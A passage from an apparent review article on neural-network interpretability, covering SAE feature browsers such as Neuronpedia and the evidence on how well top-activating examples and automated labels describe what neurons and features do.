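For a larger test, the researchers had Claude write explanations and use them to predict activations. Claude received 49 passages for each feature: ten from the highest interval, 24 from lower ones, five random ones, and ten in which the feature's top tokens appeared in other contexts. It then predicted activations for 60 new passages, 20 of which also had the top tokens in other contexts. Including such passages addressed the problem Lin had noticed in Neuronpedia's explanation game, where "the word 'cat'" could beat a more accurate description. Claude predicted the activations of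 features significantly better than those of neurons.

The result depended on how the researchers weighted the passages, however. Passages in which a feature fires were far more common in the test than in ordinary text. To correct for this, they tried giving each token from a random passage a weight of 1 and each token from an interval a weight of

density × share of the feature's firings that fall in that interval

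For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, a token from an interval with 5% of the firings has a weight of 0.000005. One random token then counts as much as 200,000 tokens from the interval. With these weights, many features scored close to zero, while neurons, which fire more often, lost less. The researchers pointed out that an explanation scores well under this method if it predicts no firing on almost every token, and that even a few wrong predictions of firing lower its score. Neither weighting is simply right, because this one measures how well the explanation would work as a detector on ordinary text, while the other measures how well it fits the firings.

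### The larger browsers of 2024

Templeton and colleagues applied the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, with SAEs of up to 34 million features. They again collected examples at evenly spaced levels of activation, but the examples readers see first in the paper come from each feature's 20 strongest. Readers have to click on the feature's number to see a larger random sample.

They interpreted these as the most extreme examples of what a feature represents. In discussing weak activations, they added that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This follows mathematically in the one-layer model of 2023, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the case that this holds in larger models rests on conjectures and informal arguments.

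For four features, Templeton and colleagues also looked beyond the top activations. They asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of each feature by how well the text matched the proposed interpretation. The strong activations all matched well, and the weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. This supports using top examples to name these four features, but the researchers had chosen the four because they were straightforward to interpret.

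The researchers also warned that a feature could respond consistently to something yet have no function. They therefore set features to artificial values and watched what the model did. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge.

OpenAI released its own viewer about two weeks later, for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. The GPT-4 SAE had 16 million features. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a note from the viewer saying that only 65,536 features were available, about 0.4% of the total, and that the examples came from the Pile, a public dataset, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Willison tried a button that opens a random feature, and his favourite find was feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions,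 and information passed to the Admiralty.

Showing examples from a different dataset can mislead readers. If a feature responds to a kind of text that is common in the training data but missing from the Pile, the page will show the Pile text that activates it most, even if the feature responds to that text only incidentally. Anthropic's browser had the same limitation. Its examples came from the Pile and Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Templeton and colleagues warned that these included none of the conversations used to turn Claude into an assistant, so features specific to such conversations might be unclear from their examples.

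In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI describes checking whether features were interpretable by displaying documents in which they were active. OpenAI acknowledges that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid, but it still published the viewer so other researchers could get a sense of the features.

### From Anthropic's viewer to Neuronpedia

Anthropic's 2023 viewer showed only Anthropic's SAEs. Callum McDougall's *SAE-VIS* (2024) announced sae_vis, an open-source library that let other researchers make similar dashboards. The library copied Anthropic's page for a single feature and also had a page organized by prompt, where a user could type some text and see which features scored highest on it. Anthropic had offered something similar for a fixed set of 25 texts.

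In a reply to the library's announcement, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had saved them the effort of writing their own. Researchers training SAEs on attention layers had also found it useful, and Neuronpedia was already using it to generate dashboards. Convenience clearly helped the format spread, but copying it also gave other researchers more to look at than a list of 20 texts, because the team it came from had looked at the whole range of activations.

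*SAEDashboard* (2024) is an adaptation of sae_vis by Decode Research, an organization that supports Neuronpedia. According to its documentation, it was designed to replicate Anthropic's visualizations and shows activations, token lists and correlations, among other things. It mainly added an export format for Neuronpedia and the ability to process large numbers of features.

Lin had begun adding SAE features to Neuronpedia by early 2024. In a message to Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small, Lin wrote that he had uploaded more than 3,000 of Bloom's features per layer and added the "Anthropic dashboard" for them. Neuronpedia's guide still calls the layout "Anthropic-style". The site added explanations, votes, comments and live testing, and gave every feature its own link, as Microscope had done for neurons.

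Neuronpedia's explanations, however, followed OpenAI's 2023 method. A language model wrote them from the top activations, whereas Anthropic had given Claude a mixture of strong, weak and random examples. A typical Neuronpedia page of this period therefore combined a dashboard based on Anthropic's with a label based on a narrower range of examples than Anthropic had used.

Neuronpedia has since grown. When Lin made its code public in March 2025, the accompanying data covered 11 models and included more than 60 million units, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations, or about 50 activations per unit. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's homepage listed 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than five terabytes of data. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models, one more model than in the November announcement. It also lists more than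 36,000 attention heads, which move information between tokens, in 37 models.

### How much of a feature's activity do 20 examples show?

Neuronpedia built the "curve" page from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens. Multiplying this total by a feature's activation density gives the number of tokens on which the feature fired. In the table, each of the top 20 examples is assumed to show one of these firings.

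| Activation density | Firings in 3.1 million tokens | Share shown by 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 | all |
| 1 in 100,000 | 31 | 64% |
| 0.003% | 94 | 21% |
| 0.008% | 252 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3,146 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 31,457 | 0.06% |

The "curve" feature has a density of 0.008%. Another Neuronpedia page, built from the same amount of text, shows a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to the word "dashboard" and has a density of 0.003%. The top examples are a substantial part of the record of activations for features this rare, and most of the record for a feature that fires on one token in 100,000.

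These figures somewhat understate the share of firings that a list shows, because a feature often fires several times in one passage. If the "dashboard" feature fires four times in each passage that activates it, its 94 firings come from about 24 passages, and a list of 20 passages shows most of them. Repetition makes little difference for common features. Even with ten firings in every example, the list for a feature with a density of 1% would show only 0.6% of its firings.

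Most of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied fired on between one in a million and one in a thousand tokens. The neurons that Geva and colleagues studied fired much more often, on at least a tenth of inputs on average. In 3.1 million tokens, such a neuron would fire more than 300,000 times, and 20 examples would show about 0.006% of those cases. Top examples are therefore a much better guide to a typical SAE feature than to a typical neuron, which was a good reason to keep them when researchers moved to SAEs.

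Some SAE features fire often, though. One on Neuronpedia fired on 1.257% of the tokens in 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 26,400 tokens, so 20 examples would show less than 0.1% of its activity. Its ten most suppressed tokens are all forms of "screen", while its most promoted tokens include fragments of computer code such as "WebServlet". A reader would need examples from the feature's whole activation range to find out what connects these tokens.

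A larger dataset is more likely to include a feature's rare uses, but a fixed number of examples then shows a smaller share of the feature's activity. For a feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, from collections of chat conversations, which suit a chat model better than the Pile does. In a dataset this size, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 1,200 times, and 20 examples would show only 1.6% of those firings. The page gives the Gemma feature's density as 0.000%, which after rounding could mean anything from no firings to about 600.

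Even a complete record of a feature's activations would leave out the passages where it was inactive. A reader may therefore settle on a pattern that fits every example but is too broad, because it also fits some of those passages. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the paper behind OpenAI's viewer, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warned that this "illusion" of interpretability can arise even with random examples of a feature's activity. They expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because the features become more specific.

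Checking for this with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method. For each of up to 16 passages that activated a feature, a program found the shortest stretch of text that still activated it, then tested which tokens in that stretch it could replace. This produced a set of short text patterns instead of an English description. They could then measure precision, the share of a pattern's matches on which the feature fires, and recall, the share of the feature's firings that the patterns match. One feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its patterns were reliable but missed almost half of its activity. Another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Low scores don't prove that a feature has no clear meaning, since short text patterns can't express a topic or a tone.

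### From the strongest passages to search and attribution graphs

Labels on Neuronpedia have become shorter. One method described the "dashboard" feature as "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and a newer one called it "dashboard". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* describes a method that gives a language model the tokens with the highest activations, with 24 tokens of text around each, and asks for a concise answer. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes a version that also supplies the ten tokens the feature most promotes. Neuronpedia designed this version to imitate the labels in Anthropic's work on attribution graphs.

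The promoted tokens are useful because some features mainly influence which word comes next. If a feature fires just before "Paris", the text up to that point may have little in common across its top examples, but "Paris" will rank high among its promoted tokens. Neuronpedia reported that the new method was better at identifying such features. The method adds evidence from the model's weights, but its passages still come from the top of the feature's activation range.

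Short labels can also hide differences. Three features in different layers of Llama 3.1 8B are all labelled "cute". Two models gave different labels, "con" and "science/tech", to the same feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. Both labels are displayed with a passage about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so one seems to describe part of a word and the other its context. Another label, from OpenAI's o3, includes what looks like part of the model's working: "TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions".

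People also use these labels to find features. Neuronpedia's search compares the meaning of a query with the text of the explanations, so a search for "science" could find the Gemma feature under one of its labels and miss it under the other. Users can also search without relying on labels by entering a passage, running the model on it and seeing which features respond most. Google's PAIR research group has published a map of features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Readers can search the map's labels to see whether a given feature is present, but a feature with a poor label may seem to be absent.

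Templeton and colleagues relied on labels similarly when they estimated how many concepts their SAEs covered. They ran Claude on the name of a concept, took the five most active features and had a model write an explanation for each. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically mentioned the concept. By this measure, the largest SAE had features for about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. Some of the remaining boroughs may have features whose explanations left out the borough's name.

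Since 2025, labels have also appeared in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model arrived at one output. Anthropic introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to reproduce the layers' outputs using features that are easier to interpret. Each node is a feature active on the prompt, and the arrows show estimates of how much that feature contributed to later features and to the output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making these graphs, with an interactive version hosted by Neuronpedia.

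The node labels in a graph come from the passages that activate each feature most strongly anywhere in a dataset, so they can mislead when a feature is only weakly active on the prompt being studied. Suppose a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A graph connecting nodes labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin" reads like an explanation of how the model found the answer, but any of these features may be only weakly active on this prompt. Of the tokens that barely activated Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, three-quarters were not Arabic, so the label "Arabic script" would usually have been misleading at that level.

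The chance of a wrong label also grows with the length of the chain. If each of the four labels has a 90% chance of being right for the prompt, and the errors are independent, all four are right about 66% of the time. Neuronpedia describes attribution graphs as hypotheses that researchers can test by intervening in the model. Here, they could switch off the "Texas" feature and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely, or replace it with a feature for California and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento.

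## How well do top examples hold up when they are tested?

Researchers have tested top examples in three ways. They have asked people to use a unit's top examples to predict how it will respond to something new, checked whether the meaning people see in the examples holds for other text, and looked for equally convincing units in networks that have learned nothing.

### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

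In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict what activates channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

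Ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as reference images, 82% with feature visualizations, and close to half the time with no reference images. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The photographs' advantage surprised the researchers, who had included them only as a baseline.

A further experiment with 23 people gave the same result, and the 13 laypeople among them did about as well as the experts. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked a channel at random or because it looked easy to interpret. The carefully chosen channels in published figures therefore don't seem to exaggerate how much people learn from such images.

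Photographs might have had an unfair advantage, because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the point of explaining a unit is to understand how it responds to natural images. That is a good answer for browsers, because their users want to know what the model does with real inputs.

But those users shouldn't expect 92% accuracy. The participants also saw the images that activated the channel least, which most browsers leave out, and a few said they had found the answer by ruling out the test image that resembled those. Participants shown only one strongly activating photograph were right 73% of the time. The test images were also extreme. Out of 50,000 photographs, the strong one ranked between 91st and 110th in activation, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. The researchers wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, and they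 warned that the result might not carry over to less extreme images.

### Finding the part that matters

A person can match photographs without knowing what in them activates the unit. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could identify which part of a photograph mattered. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel-wide square covering a different place. The square lowered the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

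Online workers answered correctly about 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs or other kinds of reference image. Without reference images they answered correctly 60% of the time, so nine top photographs added only six or seven percentage points to what people could guess from the test images alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have scored 63%.

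In one version of the test, the researchers blurred everything in the reference photographs except the patch that mattered most, similar to the highlighting in a browser. Even so, accuracy stayed in the same range.

Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points better than the workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares may explain part of the difficulty, since a square of fixed size can miss some of what activates a channel, and people tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effects. Even so, someone who sees that a channel's top photographs all show dogs may have little idea which part of a dog activates it.

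### Slightly less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to tell a strongly activating photograph from a weakly activating one. They tested 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People were right about 80% of the time when they were given photographs as examples, whichever model the units came from. Feature visualizations helped less in every model for which the researchers could make them.

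For two of the models, the researchers then made the test images less extreme but kept the nine strongly activating reference images at the top of the range. They took the strong test photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th, then the 85th. Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder tests.

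A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. But in a dataset of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 rank above it, and someone who looks at the top nine sees fewer than one in a thousand of those.

One defence of top examples is that strong activations matter most to later layers, so it may be harmless to misunderstand the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues' work on a language model supports this, since they found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. If image models are similar, people's difficulties at the 85th percentile may not matter much. But the 99th percentile is well inside the influential range, and people were already struggling there. This defence is a good reason to study strong activations, but nine examples are too few to cover them. (The comparison is rough,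 because one study ranked whole photographs and the other ranked activations at single tokens.)

The two photographs were also closer in activation in the harder tests, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers considered whether the less extreme photographs might belong to a separate kind of behaviour, which would have made the test unfair. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. This suggests the test was fair, but it doesn't show that a unit responds to only one kind of input, because different kinds can overlap in activation.

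Zimmermann and colleagues also found no clear relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it. Twenty examples cover much more of a unit's activity when it is rarely active, but that alone may not make the unit easier to understand. However, they used extreme test images, and better coverage should help most with less extreme ones.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

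For text, changing the dataset can change what a unit seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this when they tried to confirm their interpretations of neurons in BERT. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 examples from a random part of Wikipedia
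- 198,085 sentences from online novels

BERT adds a special marker to the start of each sentence. Its last layer produces 768 numbers for that marker, which people often use as a summary of the sentence. The researchers treated each number as a neuron's activation.

On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, they all began with a date and were about a planned football stadium, the Battle of Britain and a record contract. In the novels, they described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each list looks consistent, so three readers who each saw a different list would probably have been confident in three different names for the neuron.

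To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction among the 768 numbers, or ten random sentences. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples. Two people judged each set, and a pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences to count.

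| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

People found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not just imagining the ones in the top examples. But random directions had patterns as often as neurons did. Szegedy and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for images, judging by eye. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

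The experiment was small, with only five to eight neuron lists from each dataset. Annotators also knew the dataset, which may have led them to describe novels and encyclopedia articles in different terms. There may also be a common property that nobody noticed, like the V shape that Cammarata later saw in 4e:55. For instance, all nine sentences that the researchers printed for neuron 221 contain a proper name, but names are so common that this would be little help in predicting when the neuron responds strongly.

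### Why the lists disagreed

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested three causes. One is that each dataset covers a narrow slice of language. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's 768 numbers. They also compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in different datasets, and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one dataset scored higher than all ten from the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset and the reader would never have seen the other pattern.

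Top examples can also share a misleading theme because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentence furthest along a direction tends to have similar sentences close behind it, so the top ten tend to share a theme even if the direction has nothing to do with that theme. Similarly, the ten most northerly houses in a country might all be in one fishing village, even though latitude doesn't measure fishing, and the most northerly houses in the next country might be in a mining town.

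To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. The two matched better for lists in which annotators had found a pattern, with an overlap score of 0.026, against 0.010 for the other lists. Both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the support is only modest.

A few unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But neurons still seemed to change meaning between datasets after the researchers removed the most unusual 1% or 10% of sentences.

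The remaining cause is the annotators themselves. One found 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

Some directions in BERT did have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five equal bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. Within single datasets, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across all five bands in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets at once in 1.9% of cases, with almost none expected by chance. The researchers found these patterns by counting tokens over the whole range of activations, and they expected the patterns to be hard to spot in the ten top-activating sentences.

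It is uncertain how far these findings apply to today's browsers. MLP neurons have an activation function that makes the network more likely to treat each one separately, and the 768 numbers do not. The researchers looked informally at two earlier layers and saw the same effect, but they did not study single tokens. Most browsers also draw on large mixed datasets, so their lists are less likely to reflect the quirks of one website, though they may still miss some of what a unit responds to. The researchers advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

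### Do descriptions predict when a neuron fires?

A description written from top examples can be tested more strictly than a reader's impression, because it is a claim about text outside the list. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the top-rated descriptions, those that OpenAI's method had scored at least 0.8.

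For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also collected text from a large corpus on which the neuron did fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description. When they checked these test sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid. They calculated

precision = (fitting inputs on which the neuron fires) / (all fitting inputs)

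recall = (fitting inputs on which the neuron fires) / (all inputs on which the neuron fires)

On average, the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the text that matched their descriptions, and half of their activations were on text that the descriptions didn't cover. The paper reports this as a mean precision of 0.64, its term for the neuron's sensitivity, and a mean recall of 0.50.

A neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not on one about shopping on Thursday. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. The descriptions still predicted firings much better than descriptions paired with the wrong neurons, which predicted almost none correctly.

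Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which penalizes neurons with many weak activations. For the imaginary dog unit from earlier, the description "dogs" covers only 500 of 50,000 firings, so its recall is 1%. If only activations above 1 count, recall rises to 100%. But a higher threshold can't make up for a unit's failure to fire on text that fits its description. The dog unit fires on just 500 of the 5,000 snippets about dogs, so its sensitivity is 10% under either rule.

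Vague wording is also partly to blame. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to". For example, it's unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, mozzarella, or both.

The researchers then tested whether the model used the neurons as their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL could correctly complete sentences such as "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons store the year, copying their activations from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places.

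Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, though descriptions of numbers did somewhat better. Choosing the neurons whose measured activations best tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So the activations contained useful information that the descriptions had lost.

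The researchers found no individual neuron that changed the answer when swapped. The descriptions of single neurons could still be right, because several neurons may store the same fact, as Shone and Dunlap's later results suggest.

These results are from 2023 and concern an old model. Newer descriptions have done well on some demanding tests, including Tigges and colleagues' simulation test.

### Testing sensitivity without a description

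When a unit does not activate on text that fits its description, the problem may lie with either the unit or the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by not using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated an SAE feature, and it wrote ten similar ones. Ten of the 15 were top examples, and they sampled the other five favouring stronger activations. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that activated it.

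In early trials, the researchers included an automated description of the feature in the prompt, and the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. They thought the descriptions were sometimes too general. Like the swaps in GPT-2 XL, this result suggests that some errors blamed on top examples arise when a model turns the examples into a label.

Tian and colleagues studied an SAE with about a million features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The 82 are only 6% of the interpretable features, though the researchers say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. For the other 94%, a language model shown the top examples and a few others could write text that activated the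 feature more than half the time.

Chance can't explain most of the failures. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 of the 1,347 would fire on five or fewer of their ten passages by chance, far fewer than the 82 that did. The passages that failed were also mostly good imitations of the examples. Judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, without knowing which had failed. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for real activating text.

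One known cause is feature absorption. Training an SAE penalizes it for using many features at once, so when a specific feature such as "algebra" fires, a broader one such as "maths" may not. The top examples for "maths" would then contain no algebra, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that it was missing.

Sensitivity falls as SAEs grow. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven kinds of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large ones.

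These averages probably overstate how well the features hold up. The researchers left out any feature with fewer than 15 activations in two million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when they cut its examples to about 20 tokens. In the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the features, including rare ones and ones that depend on long passages. The test also treated weak and strong activations alike, so its results don't show whether a silent feature narrowly missed firing. And because most of the examples came from the top of the activation range, the new passages mainly tested whether a feature responds to more text like its strongest examples.

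### Would a random network look just as convincing?

All the tests so far used trained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. If features from these SAEs scored as well as those from a trained model, good scores could not show that the features came from learning.

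They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and in a third, they used the model as it was before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model on nonsense input, in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

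Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE. To score each description, the model used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones on which the feature fired. The score was the chance that the model would rate a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

The gap between the scores of the trained and random versions was narrower in larger models. For the largest model, the two sets of scores overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

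A random network can do this well because it still treats each word consistently. The word "curve" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers change those numbers in a fixed way. An SAE can find a direction for "curve" whose top examples all contain the word. The description "the word 'curve'" is then correct, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. The control removes this consistency, which fits its near-chance score.

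The researchers expected the trained model's features to be more abstract, and measured this with the entropy of each feature's top examples,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. If all the activation is on one token, H is 0. If it's spread equally over eight tokens, H is 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as features came to respond to more varied words. In the random versions it stayed lower, because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

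The top examples therefore contained evidence that the scores did not reflect. Someone who read many lists from a late layer could probably tell the trained model from a random one, because only the trained model would have many features that respond to a topic even when the wording changes. But a single list of passages containing "curve" would look the same for both models.

Heap and colleagues concluded that high average scores do not, by themselves, show that an SAE has found features that the model learned and uses in its computations. They recommended routinely comparing SAEs with randomized models and measuring how abstract their features are. They also acknowledged a more favourable reading, that the SAEs correctly describe the simple computation a random network performs. Testing what a feature does to the model's predictions avoids the problem. Switching off Bricken and colleagues'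 Arabic feature made their model worse at predicting Arabic, whereas a random network already predicts text so badly that switching off a feature could not make it worse.

### Scores that miss obvious errors

Some scores don't fall when a description is deliberately made less accurate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) expresses 19 existing evaluation methods in one mathematical framework and proposes two sanity checks. The Missing Labels Test removes some of the inputs that a correct description covers, and the Extra Labels Test adds inputs that it shouldn't cover. A useful score should fall in both cases.

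The dog unit shows how a score can fail. Suppose a perfect description of its strong activations covers exactly the 500 dog snippets with a score of 8. We could judge a description by the share of the top 20 snippets it covers, or by the unit's average activation on the snippets it covers minus the average on all the others.

| What the description covers | Share of top 20 covered | Difference in average activation |
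|---|---|---|
| The 500 strong dog snippets | 100% | 7.975 |
| A random half of them | about 50% | 7.973 |
| All 500, plus 500 on which the unit is silent | 100% | 3.975 |

A description twice as broad as it should be gets a perfect score when it is tested only on top examples. The difference in averages hardly changes when a description misses half of the snippets it should match, because those 250 snippets are averaged with almost a million others.

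*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that several common methods of scoring descriptions fail at least one of the checks and can't be relied on by themselves. These include testing only on highly activating inputs, measuring the difference in average activation, and testing on a mixture of top and random inputs. Both Bills et al. and Choi et al. used such a mixture. Their scores may still be useful for choosing between two descriptions of the same unit, but a high score doesn't show that a description is accurate.

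Testing rare features with only random inputs would take a lot of computation. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000, a language model would have to judge about two million tokens of random text to cover 20 firings.

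## What else could a browser show first?

Most dashboards already include some alternatives to top examples, such as examples from lower activation ranges, lists of promoted tokens and live testing, but they usually open with a label written from the top examples. A browser could instead open with the unit's effect on the output, the result of changing its activation, the units active on the reader's own prompt, or text that might prove the label wrong.

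### The effect on the next word

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and promotes words about war. A label based on only the sentences or only the promoted words would be misleading, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

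The researchers measured a feature's effect on the output in two ways. VocabProj calculates which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, much as a dashboard does, then gives the top and bottom 50 to a language model, which writes a description. TokenChange holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts of 32 tokens, and records how much each token's score changes on average. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effects of later layers.

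They then tested the descriptions against both the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one that the model had written with the feature turned up and two that it had written with different random features turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

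Descriptions from top examples usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, top-example descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time and VocabProj descriptions 71%. That test is lenient, since an unrelated description of a neuron would pass about half the time. On the output test, for one group of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with top-example descriptions and 57% with VocabProj descriptions, where guessing would give 33%.

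Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best for the Gemma features. Adding output tokens to the top examples raised the pass rate even on the input test, from about 57% to 67%, so the tokens a feature promotes apparently also help show what activates it.

Output tokens can also give a browser something to show for a feature that has no examples. In some Gemma 2 SAEs, up to 29% of features never fired on the dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output tokens to write prompts for a sample of these "dead" features, and got 62% of those in the model's running total to fire, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. They tried 1,600 prompts per feature, and most of those that worked contained a single token after the start-of-text marker. This shows that some dead features can fire, but not what they do in ordinary text.

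VocabProj takes almost no compute. TokenChange needs a separate run for every feature, so it takes little compute for one feature but a lot for a whole browser. At 1,024 tokens per feature, running it on all 32,768 features of the Llama SAE on Neuronpedia would take about 34 million tokens, while one pass over 3.1 million tokens produces top examples for all of them.

### What the weights show, and where they mislead

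A list of tokens is only useful if the tokens have something in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that this depends heavily on the layer. They described features from the weights alone, without a dataset. Their output list contains the tokens a feature promotes, calculated much as on a dashboard. Their input list contains the tokens that tend to switch the feature on, and it uses a separate direction, e, that determines when the feature fires. If E contains the embedding of every token, then

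input scores = e · Eᵀ

and the tokens with the highest scores make up the list. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens had most of the score.

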